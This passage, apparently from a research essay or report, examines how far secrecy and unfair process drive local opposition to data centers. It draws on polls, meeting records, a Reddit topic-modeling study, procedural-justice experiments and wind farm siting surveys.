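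The topic list is a bigger problem for measuring procedural grievances, because it has no code for secrecy, notice or the chance to speak. The closest code, equity, covers both fairness in "the siting process" and how benefits and burdens are distributed among residents, so it combines a procedural grievance with a substantive concern. The published charts also omit it. A complaint that the council had negotiated a tax break in secret would probably be coded as "agreements or deals," and a complaint that notice came two days before the hearing might not be coded under any topic. The results therefore don't show how common procedural grievances are at meetings. The list also has no code for objections to AI itself.

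A second analysis of meetings suggests that process is not the main complaint in most places. In *Real Fears, Travelling Facts*, Adhikari (2026) examined 3,332 mentions of Google, Amazon and Meta data centers at local meetings in 46 states between March and May 2026. Adhikari works for GatherGov, a company that tracks local government meetings. Of the public's mentions, 77% were negative, compared with 24% of officials' mentions. The leading concerns in the roughly 1,800 negative mentions were rates and energy (729, or about 40%), infrastructure (680) and water (560, or 31%). Adhikari gives no count for secrecy or notice, but neither was among the leading concerns.

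Hermantown, Minnesota, was the exception in Adhikari's analysis. One opposition group there appeared at meetings at least seven times in three months. Residents complained about the nondisclosure agreements and Google's hidden identity, and said the city had quietly changed its zoning so that a heavy industrial facility could count as "light industrial." In El Paso, Texas, by contrast, the main concern was water, and 99% of mentions were negative. Hermantown became one of the best-known disputes in the country partly because of the secrecy, so people who follow the news will probably overestimate how typical it is.

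### How much of the opposition on Reddit concerns secrecy

The highest published figure for procedural complaints comes from Reddit, a website where users post links and text for others to discuss. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, collected 798 posts about data centers and the 102,328 comments beneath them. An AI model, DeepSeek v3.1, judged whether each post favored data centers, opposed them or took no position, and wrote an explanation of one or two sentences. About 31% of the posts were against data centers and 12% in favor. Koyama and colleagues then sorted 243 opposing posts by topic:

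| Group of opposing posts | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resource consumption and scarcity | 104 | 42.8% |
| Contested siting and secrecy | 83 | 34.2% |
| Political opposition, such as calls for a national pause | 31 | 12.8% |
| Political and corporate accountability, including who pays | 20 | 8.2% |
| Unassigned | 5 | 2.1% |

The way the groups were formed doesn't support the conclusion that a third of opponents object to secrecy. Koyama and colleagues used topic modeling, which sorts texts into groups without anyone choosing the groups in advance. One program turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A second program shortens the lists, in this case to five numbers each, and a third finds groups of texts with similar numbers. Each group becomes a topic. To find out what a topic is about, the researchers list the words that are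 common in that group and rarer in the others. Someone then interprets the words and posts and names the topic. Here DeepSeek wrote the summary of each group's theme.

The name "secrecy" describes its group only loosely. The group's ten most characteristic words include "power," "electricity," "grid," "city," "planning," "tax" and "land," but nothing like "secret," "hidden" or "notice." Four of the ten also appear in the top ten for the resources group. In the post that Koyama and colleagues chose as representative, the writer attacks the government of New Brunswick, Canada, for encouraging a 400-megawatt data center while warning residents about power shortages. The writer's anger at the government is mostly about electricity.

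The procedure could also have undercounted complaints about secrecy, because each post could belong to only one group. A post about both water and secrecy had to go in one or the other. One popular post, for example, complained that a Wyoming data center would use five times as much power as the state's residents, "but no one knows who is using it."

The rules for judging posts could also have skewed the result. The model had to count a post as opposed if it raised concerns about resources, money or health, or if it reported that a data center had been rejected. No rule covered secrecy, so the model may have lowered the share of procedural complaints by classing some purely procedural posts as having no position. The rule about rejections could have raised the share by bringing in news stories about council votes, which naturally contain words like "city" and "planning." The true share of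 opposing posts that complain about process could be well above or below 34.2%.

The large number of comments doesn't help, because the program didn't use them to form these groups. It sorted DeepSeek's explanations of the posts rather than the posts themselves, because many posts contained links and fragments of code that made them harder to process.

Reddit users also don't represent affected communities, as Koyama and colleagues acknowledge. People can post about projects far from where they live, and many of the posts concerned national news. The five phrases that attracted the most engagement in opposing posts came from three news stories, including Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause on new data centers. Residents who don't use Reddit are missing from the data, even if they are active in local opposition. The study is better evidence that anger about the planning process is a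 recognizable theme of online opposition than of how many people share that anger.

### What trackers and comment files add

Heatmap Pro, a data service from the news outlet Heatmap, tracks individual projects and the objections to them. In its data, lack of transparency "consistently ranks in the top five concerns" that opponents raise, among both approved and canceled projects. This is the clearest statistical evidence that procedural complaints are widespread in live disputes, though Heatmap doesn't explain how it counts. It also gives no percentages, so a concern in fifth place could be nearly as common as the leading one or much less common.

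Transparency is among the five most common complaints both for projects that officials approve and for those that developers cancel. If secrecy often caused otherwise tolerable projects to fail, complaints about it should be more common among canceled projects. The rankings can't show whether they are, because a complaint could rise from 10% to 30% and still rank fifth. Charlie Clynes, who tracks the projects for Heatmap, thinks secrecy has become more of an issue and angers people in a way that other issues don't. This is his impression from looking at many disputes, and none of these counts measure how strongly people feel.

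Procedural and substantive objections are hard to count separately because residents can raise both in the same comment. The City of Tucson's *Regulations for Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026) collects emails from residents about proposed rules for data centers in the Arizona city. One property owner, whose well is already 500 feet deep and also serves four other properties, fears that data centers will lower the water table and objects to noise, light and heat. In the same email, the owner asks why they learned of the plans only by chance on Facebook, and says the city should have sent a notice months earlier. Another resident writes at length about water and power bills, then asks for more transparency and complains of measures "carried out behind closed doors."

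A researcher who assigned each email to its main topic would file both under water and record no procedural complaints. If the researcher counted every topic instead, both emails would include a procedural complaint, and the study could report that all the opponents in its sample objected to the process. Both counts would be accurate, so anyone comparing studies needs to know which method each one used.

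### Why disputes produce more procedural complaints

Most people who answer a national poll have no procedural grievance, such as a missed notice or an official who refused to answer questions. Gallup asked about a hypothetical data center "in your area," and Axios reported that only a small fraction of the opponents in Milltown Partners' poll live near a data center. Their objections concern things anyone can learn from the news. Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) reports that 67% of the 6,872 voters in the Milltown poll pointed to rising energy bills and 59% complained that the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations.

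If experience explains the difference, procedural complaints should be more common in places with a contested proposal than in similar places without one. A pollster could check this by asking the same open question in both. National polls can't be used to test it, because even a sample of several thousand would include few people from any one dispute. Pew found that 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centers called them mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. Greater exposure is therefore associated with more substantive concern too, so procedural complaints may add to people's other objections rather than replace them.

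People who attend meetings are also an unusual group. In Verasight's survey, 25.5% of adults said they would consider publicly opposing a data center at a local meeting, and 40.1% would consider signing a petition. Far fewer than a quarter of adults actually speak at these meetings. Those who do come have given up an evening and have often dealt with the council before, so they have had far more opportunity than a poll respondent to find out who knew what and when.

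The setting also affects which arguments are worth making, because opponents have limited time to speak at a hearing and good reason to choose objections that officials can act on. A planning board deciding on a rezoning can act on objections about land use, but it can do little about the objection that AI will put people out of work. This may be one reason land use was the most common topic in the meetings that Rauh and colleagues studied, although the opponents Gallup surveyed talked mainly about water and energy. Procedural complaints are useful at almost any hearing. Officials can postpone a vote without deciding who is right about the water table, and a complaint about public notice may later support a lawsuit, as it did in Prince William County.

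If people complain about process because officials shut them out, polls of the general public underestimate how much process matters to host communities. But if they complain about it because doing so is useful, records of hearings overestimate how much it matters. Both reasons could apply at the same meeting. Because of their question format, Pew and Verasight would have found no procedural complaints even if every respondent had one.

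In live disputes, energy, infrastructure and water are more common complaints than process, both in Adhikari's counts and in the Reddit study, even though that study defines secrecy broadly. But the records show that procedural grievances are a regular part of local opposition, which is not apparent from the national polls.

### Why stated reasons are weak evidence of causes

Suppose a perfect survey found that 30% of opponents in a town complained about secrecy. This would not show that secrecy caused any of the opposition, because 30% of supporters might have the same complaint. A pollster has to ask both groups the same question to find what separates them.

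Gallup compared opposition among people with and without two general worries. Among people who worry about the quality of the environment, 78% oppose a local data center, compared with 52% of those who don't, a gap of 26 points. Among people who worry about the availability and affordability of energy, 73% are opposed, compared with 65% of those who don't, a gap of only 8 points. Yet opponents mentioned energy use as a reason as often as water use. Worry about energy seems to be common among both opponents and non-opponents, so it does little to predict who is opposed, even though many opponents sincerely name it. These are correlations, and a third factor such as party could produce some of the gap. None of the polls allows this comparison for people who think officials approve data centers unfairly.

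The number of people who mention a reason is also weak evidence of how much it matters to them. Half of opponents might mention water because it comes to mind first, and most of those people might still oppose the data center if it used none. A complaint that only a tenth of opponents mention could be decisive for everyone who makes it.

Opponents also pick up reasons from one another. Adhikari followed one story through meetings across the country. In March 2026, Amazon agreed to pay $20.5 million, without admitting guilt, to settle a lawsuit over nitrate in the groundwater of Morrow County, Oregon. Amazon was one of 17 defendants, and the state had identified the contamination by 1990, before Amazon opened its first data center there in 2011. Speakers elsewhere usually left out the other defendants. In Kansas, one said the nitrates had "actually caused rare cancers and miscarriages," which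 no official public health study has established. By the time a Michigan committee heard the story, it included a 46% increase in rare cancers that appears nowhere in the reporting. In Hermiston, Oregon, next to Morrow County, the council discussed public safety fees for Amazon and nobody mentioned cancer.

The speakers may well have believed what they said. The story may have turned some of them against a project, while others may have opposed it already and found the story when they looked for arguments. A transcript looks the same in both cases. The second case is more likely with organized groups, whose members arrive with the same research, so a count of mentions partly measures how widely an argument has spread.

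A substantive concern can also have a procedural cause. Secrecy can raise perceived risk, as it did for McCallister in Texas, and Heatmap's reporter thinks it makes later debates about energy or water almost impossible for developers to win. If secrecy makes a resident worry about water and the resident tells a pollster so, the pollster will record a substantive concern, even though openness might have prevented it.

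People who complain about the process can also object to the project itself. Ginny Marcille-Kerslake, an organizer in Pennsylvania for the environmental group Food & Water Watch, told Heatmap that when people get no answers from a developer, "there's an automatic lack of trust." Classified by topic, that is a procedural grievance. But Marcille-Kerslake also said that full transparency would not help developers, "because what they're building is not wanted." An organizer who opposes the rapid building of data centers has an interest in saying so, and Heatmap's reporter was not entirely convinced. Determining whether opponents object to the process or the project requires cases in which the process changes and the project does not, or experiments that vary the two separately, because more interviews can't settle the question.

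## How a fair hearing and a welcome outcome affect acceptance

Psychologists have studied the effects of process and outcome separately since the 1970s, though in experiments with mock trials, small sums of money and hypothetical policies rather than data centers. They have found that people value procedural fairness, the perceived fairness of how officials decide, apart from what they decide. People also accept a decision more readily when it gives them what they wanted, which researchers call outcome favorability. Researchers disagree about how much a fairer process adds to acceptance, especially among the people who lose.

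### Why people want to be heard

John Thibaut and Laurens Walker began this research by studying how people settle legal disputes. Their 1975 work distinguishes process control from decision control. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) defines process control as the extent to which people can present evidence before a decision, and decision control as having a say in the decision itself. A resident who speaks for three minutes at a rezoning hearing has a little process control and no decision control, while a referendum would give her some of both. Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted process control mainly because they expected it to get them a better result. If that were the only reason, people would not care about speaking once the decision had been made.

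Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed another reason, group-value theory, in 1988. It holds that people care about their standing in the groups they belong to and take being heard as a sign of the group's respect. If so, being heard should matter even when it can't change the outcome. The Hermantown residents who said they felt betrayed and lied to were describing an insult as well as a lost chance to influence the council.

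People may also use fairness as a substitute for facts they can't check. According to fairness heuristic theory, which Cropanzano and colleagues (2001) discuss in a review of research on fairness at work, people who depend on an authority but can't tell whether it is trustworthy judge it by how it treats people. In experiments by Kees van den Bos, Henk Wilke and Lind (1998), a fair procedure made a large difference to people who knew nothing about the authority's trustworthiness, and less difference to people who already knew whether to trust it. Residents facing a confidential water contract are in the first group's position. If the theory is right, publishing the water figures in a form that outsiders can check should make residents care less about how the board ran its hearing.

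According to *The Fair Process Effect* (Van den Bos, 2023), judgments of unfairness often begin as a hunch that something isn't right, and groups may then help people interpret it. Residents may therefore be sincere when they complain about an NDA, even if they learned from an opposition group why they should mind it.

Voice is only one part of fairness. Gerald Leventhal and colleagues (1980) proposed six criteria, and the table applies each to a data center.

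| Criterion | What officials should do | How they could break it in siting |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Treat similar cases alike | Give a warehouse's neighbors 30 days' notice and a data center's neighbors three |
| No self-interest | Keep personal gain out of the decision | Let a commissioner vote on a rezoning that raises the value of the commissioner's own land |
| Accuracy | Rely on correct information | Approve a water contract before anyone has measured what the aquifer can supply |
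| Correctability | Leave a way to fix mistakes | Sign a contract with no exit, then discover that the power estimate was wrong |
| Representation | Consider everyone the decision affects | Hear city residents but not the well owners just outside the city limits |
| Ethics | Keep to ordinary moral standards | Deny that a data center is coming while knowing that it is |

Secrecy can break several of these at once, since people can't correct a figure they haven't seen or speak about a project they haven't heard of. A hearing doesn't guarantee the rest, because a board could listen to everyone in the county and still rely on the wrong water figures.

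### Speaking before the decision, after it, or not at all

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value a say that can't change anything. They gave 179 undergraduates a scheduling task and a target for how much work to finish. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set the target. Others gave it only afterward, when it could no longer make a difference, and the rest had no say.

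Students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings, followed by those who spoke afterward and then those who had no say. Students who spoke beforehand also felt more in control, which explained some but not all of the benefit of having a say. Both theories therefore got some support. Thibaut and Walker's theory can explain why speaking before the decision led to higher ratings than speaking afterward, but not why speaking afterward led to higher ratings than having no say.

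OpenAI held its listening session in Effingham County after it had already made its deal, so residents had a voice only after the decision. Going by this experiment, they should have felt more fairly treated than if there had been no meeting, but less fairly treated than if the meeting had been held while the county could still refuse. The experiment can't show whether the session made anyone more willing to live near the data center. The students were rating fairness, and they risked only some extra work on a classroom task.

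Hirschl's *Fair Process Matters* offers some evidence from real politics that participation helps even without influence. It concludes that taking part in drafting a constitution can raise public support for it, whether or not participation changes the text, because the process appears fair. This may not hold for a project whose burdens fall on a few hundred households at the edge of town, since a constitution's burdens are rarely so concentrated.

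### When a hearing makes things worse

Sham consultation is asking people for their views on a settled question while implying that it is still open. It can produce what Robert Folger and colleagues (1979) called the "frustration effect", in which people who have a say and then see it change nothing end up more dissatisfied than people who never had one. In their experiments on unfair pay, this happened mainly when people learned that a peer also thought the outcome was unfair. At a public hearing on a data center, a frustrated speaker may be sitting among several hundred people who also think the outcome is unfair.

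In their 1988 review, Lind and Tyler thought frustration effects were uncommon. The scheduling experiment didn't produce one, since speaking still helped even after the target was set. One likely reason is that the students knew the experimenter had already set it, so nobody had led them to expect any influence. If so, a county that has already signed a contract would do better to tell residents what they can still change than to hold an open-ended hearing. Nobody has tested this on data centers, and residents who are told the truth may still be furious about the contract.

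### How much process and outcome each add

Much of the research on procedural fairness does not test whether a better process makes people accept a decision. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 500 journal articles and found only 52 with experiments that changed the actual procedure. Only three of those measured acceptance of the decision.

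They then ran 28 experiments of their own in Sweden. In most, people read about a decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. In nine, they gave high school classes real money, about $290 on average, to keep for a party or donate to Doctors Without Borders. They recorded what each person wanted, varied how the decision was made, and then asked how fair the procedure was and how willing the person was to accept the result.

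Their model has four main effects. A fairer procedure can raise people's fairness ratings (A), and higher ratings can raise acceptance (B). A welcome outcome can also raise the fairness ratings (C), and it can raise acceptance directly (D). The arithmetic is easiest to follow in one experiment, in which 312 travelers at Gothenburg's main station read that either a referendum or expert officials had decided on the school ban. All the effects are on a scale from 0 to 1:

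- The referendum raised fairness ratings by 0.285, and a full point of perceived fairness was worth 0.378 in acceptance. Multiplying the two gives 0.108. A small direct effect of −0.011 brings the referendum's total effect on acceptance to 0.097.
- Getting the preferred result raised fairness ratings by 0.196, which was worth 0.074 in acceptance. It also added 0.323 directly, for a total of 0.397.

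A welcome result therefore raised acceptance about four times as much as a referendum did, and a referendum gives citizens about as much say as a government can offer. The next table compares this experiment with three others.

| Experiment | Difference in procedure | Effect of procedure on acceptance | Effect of a welcome outcome on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 312 travelers, religious symbols in schools | Referendum or expert officials | 0.097 | 0.397 |
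| 118 students, class money | Experts decide, with or without hearing students | 0.015 (not significant) | 0.177 |
| 210 students, class money | Fair vote or forced second vote | 0.135 | 0.249 |
| 1,001 adults, local ban on begging | Referendum or elected council | 0.024 (not significant) | 0.416 |

Across the 27 main experiments by Esaiasson and colleagues, the average effect on acceptance was about 0.33 for a welcome outcome and 0.04 for procedure. The outcome effect was statistically significant in all 27 experiments, and the procedure effect in only seven. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome effect as consistently about twice as strong as the procedure effect, but that is close to the smallest ratio in their results.

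The experiment in which some students discussed a question before experts decided it is the closest to a siting hearing. Students who had the discussion thought the procedure was fairer, by 0.166, but were hardly more willing to accept the decision. The experiment had only 118 students, so the true effect on acceptance could plausibly be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.10. The upper end would be more than half the effect of getting the result they wanted.

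These results cast serious doubt on whether better hearings would end opposition to data centers. But there are two reasons not to apply the ratio directly to siting.

Most of the experiments compared procedures that a reasonable person could defend, such as a referendum and a council vote. In the exception, the experimenter made students vote again when their class's vote went the wrong way. Being forced to vote again reduced acceptance by more than half as much as getting the unwanted result did. An unannounced vote on a secret contract is closer to that forced second vote than to a choice between a council and a referendum. Repairing a flagrant abuse could therefore increase acceptance more than improving an adequate process would.

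The comparison is also between completely reversing the decision and changing how officials made it. A county can't win acceptance of a data center by canceling it, but it can offer a smaller water contract or a larger buffer. The experiments don't show whether such a partial concession would increase acceptance more than a fairer process would.

Esaiasson and colleagues limit their claim to specific policy decisions and accept that fair procedures may build trust in government over time. A county that consistently holds fair hearings might therefore face less suspicion over its next project, even if the hearings do little to make people accept the current one.

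### How the result colors the process

In 25 of the 27 main experiments, people thought the procedure was fairer if they liked the result. In the experiment on whether students were heard, getting the preferred result raised fairness ratings by 0.297, compared with 0.166 for being heard.

Doherty and Wolak (2012) found in *When Do the Ends Justify the Means?* that people judged clearly fair or clearly unfair political procedures without much bias, but relied on their own preferences when the procedure was ambiguous. Supporters and opponents of a data center should then largely agree that it is wrong to lie to neighbors about the project, but disagree more about whether 12 days' notice was enough.

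In a separate survey experiment and a real case, Esaiasson and co-authors found that politicians gained more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion, but only if people believed the politicians had paid attention. People who disliked the policy particularly struggled to believe this. A board that listened carefully and then approved a data center could therefore face the same complaint as a board that had made up its mind a year earlier.

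The process may matter least to people who object on moral grounds. The psychologist Linda Skitka argues that people with a strong moral conviction about an outcome judge its fairness mostly by whether it matches that conviction. In her experiments on criminal trials, people thought it unfair to convict a defendant they believed innocent or acquit one they believed guilty, even when the investigation and trial were proper. Proper procedure mattered only when they weren't sure whether the defendant was guilty.

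Researchers at the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business found something similar with a university decision. They told some students they could express their concerns in a public forum and told others they could not. Among students who felt the decision violated their values or identity, the forum did little or nothing to make it seem fair.

Someone who believes it is wrong to build advanced AI at all would probably react to a data center in the same way. A hearing has a better chance with a neighbor worried about noise, because she may be unsure how loud the building will be. But the topic of an objection doesn't show whether it is a moral one. A farmer may see protecting the aquifer as a moral duty, and plenty of people dislike AI without moral conviction. Pollsters would have to ask how strongly people hold their view and on what grounds, as well as what it is about.

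### Why process may matter most to the people who lose

Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 independent samples and found that the fairness of the process affected people's reactions more when the outcome was bad. The outcome also mattered more when the process was unfair, and people reacted especially badly to an unfair process combined with a bad outcome.

Many of the studies examined workplace decisions that imposed real losses on employees. In a survey of 732 clerical employees whose company had introduced a smoking ban, a thorough, considerate explanation made the most difference to the heavier smokers, who had the most to lose. In a study of 218 people who had lost their jobs and were applying for unemployment benefits, late notice of the layoff was associated with wanting the government to regulate layoffs, especially among those who thought the employer had given them little severance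 pay or other help.

One explanation is that people who get what they want have little reason to examine how the decision was made, while people who lose look for a cause and find one in an unfair process. An unfair process also makes them less confident that future decisions will go better, so the present loss matters more.

This is the opposite of the pattern in the invented 2×2 example. There, opening the process raised support by 18 points when harm was low and only 6 when it was high. Suppose the numbers were instead like this:

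| Support for the project (invented numbers) | High harm | Low harm |
|---|---|---|
| Closed process | 20% | 50% |
| Open process | 38% | 56% |

Now an open process adds 18 points when harm is high and 6 when it is low. A county following the original example would focus on openness for its least harmful projects, where openness would gain the most support. Under Brockner and Wiesenfeld's pattern, openness would matter most to the people living closest to the most harmful projects. Later experiments have also found the pattern in the original example, mostly among people who distrust the authority. A county that has already lost its residents' trust might therefore gain little from a fair hearing unless it also improves the project.

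*Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, by Magalhães and Abril, reports that later researchers have found the Brockner and Wiesenfeld pattern in politics. Esaiasson and colleagues, however, found no interaction in their Swedish data. The results may differ because the researchers measured different things. Many of the studies in Brockner and Wiesenfeld's 1996 review asked about trust in a manager, commitment to a company or the fairness of the procedure itself. A laid-off worker can respect an employer for giving fair notice and still reject the layoff. The review gives no average size for the interaction because Brockner and Wiesenfeld thought the reactions were too varied to combine. Its main table includes only studies that found an interaction on at least one important measure, though a footnote lists several that found none or the reverse.

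The evidence that a fair process reduces people's anger at the authority is stronger than the evidence that it makes them accept the authority's decision. In a data center dispute, a fair hearing could reduce the number of people trying to vote out the commissioners without reducing the number trying to stop construction.

### Feeling heard and still losing

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separated feeling heard from trusting the decision. In it, 181 Americans recruited online voted on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage. The researchers arranged for every decision to go against the participant. Before voting, about half the participants had talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. About half, chosen separately, explored a display that arranged other participants by predicted support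 for each proposal and played recordings about their experiences.

The interview increased people's sense of being heard by about half a standard deviation, but had no significant effect on their trust in the decision or their willingness to abide by it. The display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and probably also raised willingness to abide by it, by about 0.34. Support for the policies barely changed, so people came to trust decisions they still disagreed with. These results support procedural fairness theory more than most of the Swedish results do, and they suggest that seeing other people's reasons can help more than giving one's own.

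The display raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had also done the interview, 0.53 less than among those who had not. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees felt more invested and so reacted more negatively when they lost, which would be a mild form of the frustration effect.

One participant described judging the process by its result, almost exactly as the Swedish experiments would predict: "When it went my way... they must have listened." The participant would not have felt heard if the decision had gone the other way. This was one of 22 people interviewed afterward, and the comment may have been hypothetical, since the experiment was set up so that nobody won. The comment illustrates how people can infer a fair hearing from a win, but it can't show how common that is.

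The experiment also gives a reason to be wary of making perceived fairness a goal. The researchers selected the people in each display so that the crowd appeared to oppose the participant's view and match the decision, and participants trusted the decision more after exploring that crowd. A developer could raise trust in the same way with a handpicked panel of residents.

### What would show that a complaint about process is a cause

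In a survey of a town with a proposed data center, people who call the process unfair will almost certainly be more likely to oppose the project. That would be true even if the process had caused none of the opposition, because disliking the project makes the process look worse. In the Swedish begging experiment, people who thought the procedure was fairer were much more willing to accept the decision. Holding a referendum made the procedure seem fairer but hardly changed acceptance.

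The most direct test of whether procedural grievances cause opposition would be to vary the process at random and keep the project the same. A state could randomly choose half the districts around several proposed sites and send residents there the draft contracts and an invitation to speak before their county signs anything. If procedural grievances do cause opposition, fewer people in those districts should oppose the project. Higher fairness ratings alone wouldn't be enough to show this. Detecting a drop in opposition from 60% to 55% would take about 1,500 people in each group, and more if neighbors influence one another. A cheaper survey experiment would describe the same data center to everyone and randomly tell some of them that officials had signed an NDA, though people may react less strongly to a hypothetical NDA than to a real one.

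Timing can also help show whether secrecy causes opposition. Suppose researchers surveyed residents about a project before and after its NDA became public. If neutral residents turned against the project when they learned of the NDA, and nothing else had changed, the secrecy would be a cause. If the secrecy had this effect by making them fear for their wells, an independent study of the water supply might reduce their opposition when an apology would not.

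Another good way to test whether people object to secrecy itself is to see how they react when a secret decision goes the other way, such as when a county board rejects a data center in a closed meeting. If the project's opponents complained, their objection to closed meetings would not depend on the result. If only its supporters complained, both sides would probably be judging the process by whether they liked the outcome. Even opponents who consistently objected to closed meetings might oppose the data center for other reasons.

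A new hearing, such as the one Botetourt County may hold, is a weaker test. It may provoke a frustration effect if the board can't change anything, and if the board does change the project, opposition could fall just because the terms are better. The most informative case would be a board that was free to refuse or amend a project, listened, and approved it unchanged. Opponents would also have to believe that the board had been free to refuse, and people who have just lost are the least likely to believe that.

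## Wind farms: whether exclusion causes opposition

Researchers have studied opposition to wind farms for more than 20 years, and the disputes resemble those over data centers. A developer secures land privately, a public body approves the project, and neighbors object both to the turbines and to how they found out about them. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of people near finished wind farms. These surveys show a strong link between feeling excluded and disliking the project, but they are weaker evidence about which causes the other.

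The research began with a puzzle that Bell, Gray and Haggett (2005) described in *The 'Social Gap' in Wind Farm Siting Decisions*. About 80% of people in Britain supported wind energy, but developers had brought only about a quarter of the contracted capacity into operation. They called the difference between high support in opinion surveys and the low success rate of planning applications the social gap. The United States also has fierce local disputes, and at least 15% of its counties had effectively halted new large wind or solar projects by early 2024, according to a USA Today count cited by Outka and Stokes (2026).

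### Three explanations for the social gap

MaREI's *Public Response to RE Developments* (2018), from an Irish energy research center, summarizes the three explanations that Bell and colleagues proposed. The first is a democratic deficit, in which most people want the wind farm but an opposing minority controls the decision. The second is qualified support, in which people like wind power but only with proper siting, controls and limits. The third is self-interest, often called NIMBY ("not in my backyard"), in which people want wind power as long as it is somewhere else.

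A better process would help in some of these cases more than in others. If a minority is blocking a popular project, earlier and broader consultation could bring out the project's supporters. People with qualified support might accept the project if consultation led to a better site or stricter noise limits. But people who simply want the turbines elsewhere would use any further consultation to object.

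The Dutch researcher Maarten Wolsink argued in 2000 that self-interest explains only a small part of the resistance to wind farms. He distinguished four kinds of opponent, only one of which is a true NIMBY. The second kind rejects wind power everywhere, and the third objects to a particular plan because they think it is a bad one. The fourth starts out in favor and turns against the project while it is being discussed. Exclusion is most likely to be the cause in this fourth group, though people can also change their minds because they learn how tall the turbines will be.

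Aitken (2010) questioned whether the puzzle was as large as researchers assumed. She argued that they had accepted the high support reported in polls with little discussion of who commissioned the polls, how the pollsters chose their samples or how they worded the questions. If the polls exaggerate support for wind power, fewer opponents are former supporters whose change of mind a bad process might explain. Polls on data centers raise a similar doubt, since their results vary so much by pollster.

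### What turbine neighbors think of the planning

The largest body of evidence is a 2016 survey of 1,705 people living within 8 kilometers (5 miles) of a large US wind turbine. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory ran it with several universities, drawing the sample from homes near about 600 projects. *Attitudes of U.S. Wind Turbine Neighbors* (Hoen, Firestone et al., 2019) reports that 57% had a positive or very positive attitude to their local wind farm, 34% were neutral and 8% were negative.

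These results give little support to the NIMBY explanation. Distance and attitude were almost unrelated, whereas those living closest should have been the most negative if people objected mainly to having turbines nearby. After statistical adjustment, people within 0.8 kilometers were even slightly more positive than those at least 4.8 kilometers away. That comparison understates objections to living close, though, because one of the adjustments was for whether people could hear the turbines, and noise is a main reason for those objections.

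Hoen and colleagues found that attitude correlated more strongly with the perceived fairness of the planning process (0.64, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with anything else they measured. The correlation with how well people thought the turbines looked and fitted the landscape was 0.57.

Hoen and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much attitudes differed between people who gave different answers about fairness but were alike in other measured ways. They adjusted for factors including distance, noise, payments from the project, age and income. On a five-point attitude scale, people who called the process "not at all fair" scored 1.12 points lower than a middle group, and people who called it "very fair" scored 1.15 points higher. The gap between the two ends was 2.27 points, more than the distance from "negative" to "positive."

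Firestone, Hoen and colleagues (2018), in *Reconsidering Barriers to Wind Power Projects*, used the same survey to look more closely at people who had lived there before construction and had known the wind farm was coming. Of these, 48% agreed that the developer had been open and transparent, 35% thought the community had had a say, 23% thought it had been able to influence the outcome, and only 13% felt they had had a say themselves.

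Firestone and colleagues also asked these residents whether the planning process had changed their opinion of the project. About two thirds said it had not or that they didn't know, 20% said it had made them more positive, and 13% said it had made them more negative. People aren't always right about what changed their minds, but this is one of the few results that bear directly on cause.

### Ontario and Nova Scotia

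In Canada, Ontario's Green Energy Act of 2009 took wind farm decisions away from local governments, and large companies built most of the projects. The following year, Nova Scotia started a program that guaranteed attractive electricity prices to projects that were at least 51% locally owned, for example by a municipality or a community group. Ninety Ontario townships and counties have since passed resolutions declaring themselves unwilling hosts, while Nova Scotia has no list of unwilling hosts.

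For *Procedural justice in Canadian wind energy development* (2017), Walker and Baxter sent a survey to all 1,346 homes within 2 kilometers of a turbine in ten communities, and 240 residents replied. The table gives the share who agreed with some of the survey's statements.

| Statement | Ontario | Nova Scotia |
|---|---|---|
| I approve of how the project was planned and built | 22.1% | 65.4% |
| I had ample opportunity to voice concerns before approval | 45.6% | 43.2% |
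| I felt encouraged to take part in the planning | 28.9% | 30.4% |
| Residents' concerns were adequately dealt with before approval | 17.8% | 34.4% |
| Some turbines were set farther from homes when concerns arose | 15.0% | 35.7% |
| The developer used bullying tactics | 30.5% | 8.2% |
| I felt in control of whether the turbines were built | 6.7% | 10.3% |

Approval was almost three times as high in Nova Scotia, but residents there were no more likely to say they'd had a chance to speak. Hardly anyone in either province felt in control of the decision. The provinces differed more in how developers handled complaints and treated people. If exclusion explains the gap in approval, the kind that matters is being ignored or bullied, which an extra open house would not fix.

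Other differences could explain the gap. The Ontario projects averaged 11 turbines, while six of the seven Nova Scotia projects that Walker and Baxter list had six or fewer. Only about 18% of households replied in each province, and angry residents may have been more likely to reply, particularly in Ontario, where several projects had drawn protests. Walker and Baxter warn against inferring too much about causation from the results.

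The 90 resolutions are useful because they don't depend on anyone's memory. They show that opposition spread through local governments in Ontario, the province that had taken away their authority over siting. But a township that has lost this authority has its own grievance, whatever its residents think of turbines. Ontario also built far more wind power, which gave people more to oppose.

In Nova Scotia, only about 20% of residents living near a project open to local investors knew they could invest, so the province's program doesn't show what local ownership can do for neighbors. The rules also counted anyone in the same municipality as local, and some municipalities cover more than 5,000 square kilometers. One small developer told Walker and Baxter that the projects were "not really community projects in the sense of being owned broadly by the community."

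### When the leases come first

A wind developer needs land before it needs a permit, so it talks to landowners first. Elmallah and Rand (2022), in *After the leases are signed, it's a done deal*, reconstructed the planning of two wind farms, Blue Creek in Ohio and Bent Tree in Minnesota, from permit files, ten interviews and the national survey. The title quotes a local official in Ohio describing private lease negotiations that took place before the developer applied for a permit. State officials and the developer disagreed, saying residents could have significant influence through hearings and written comments.

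Developers of both projects met the legal requirements for consultation. At Blue Creek, the developer held a public meeting before applying, and 73% of the neighbors who answered the survey had heard of the project by the time it was announced. At Bent Tree, the first public meeting came after the application, and the figure was 25%, or four or five of only 18 respondents. Most respondents at both sites said they had no say in the planning, including many who were receiving money from the project.

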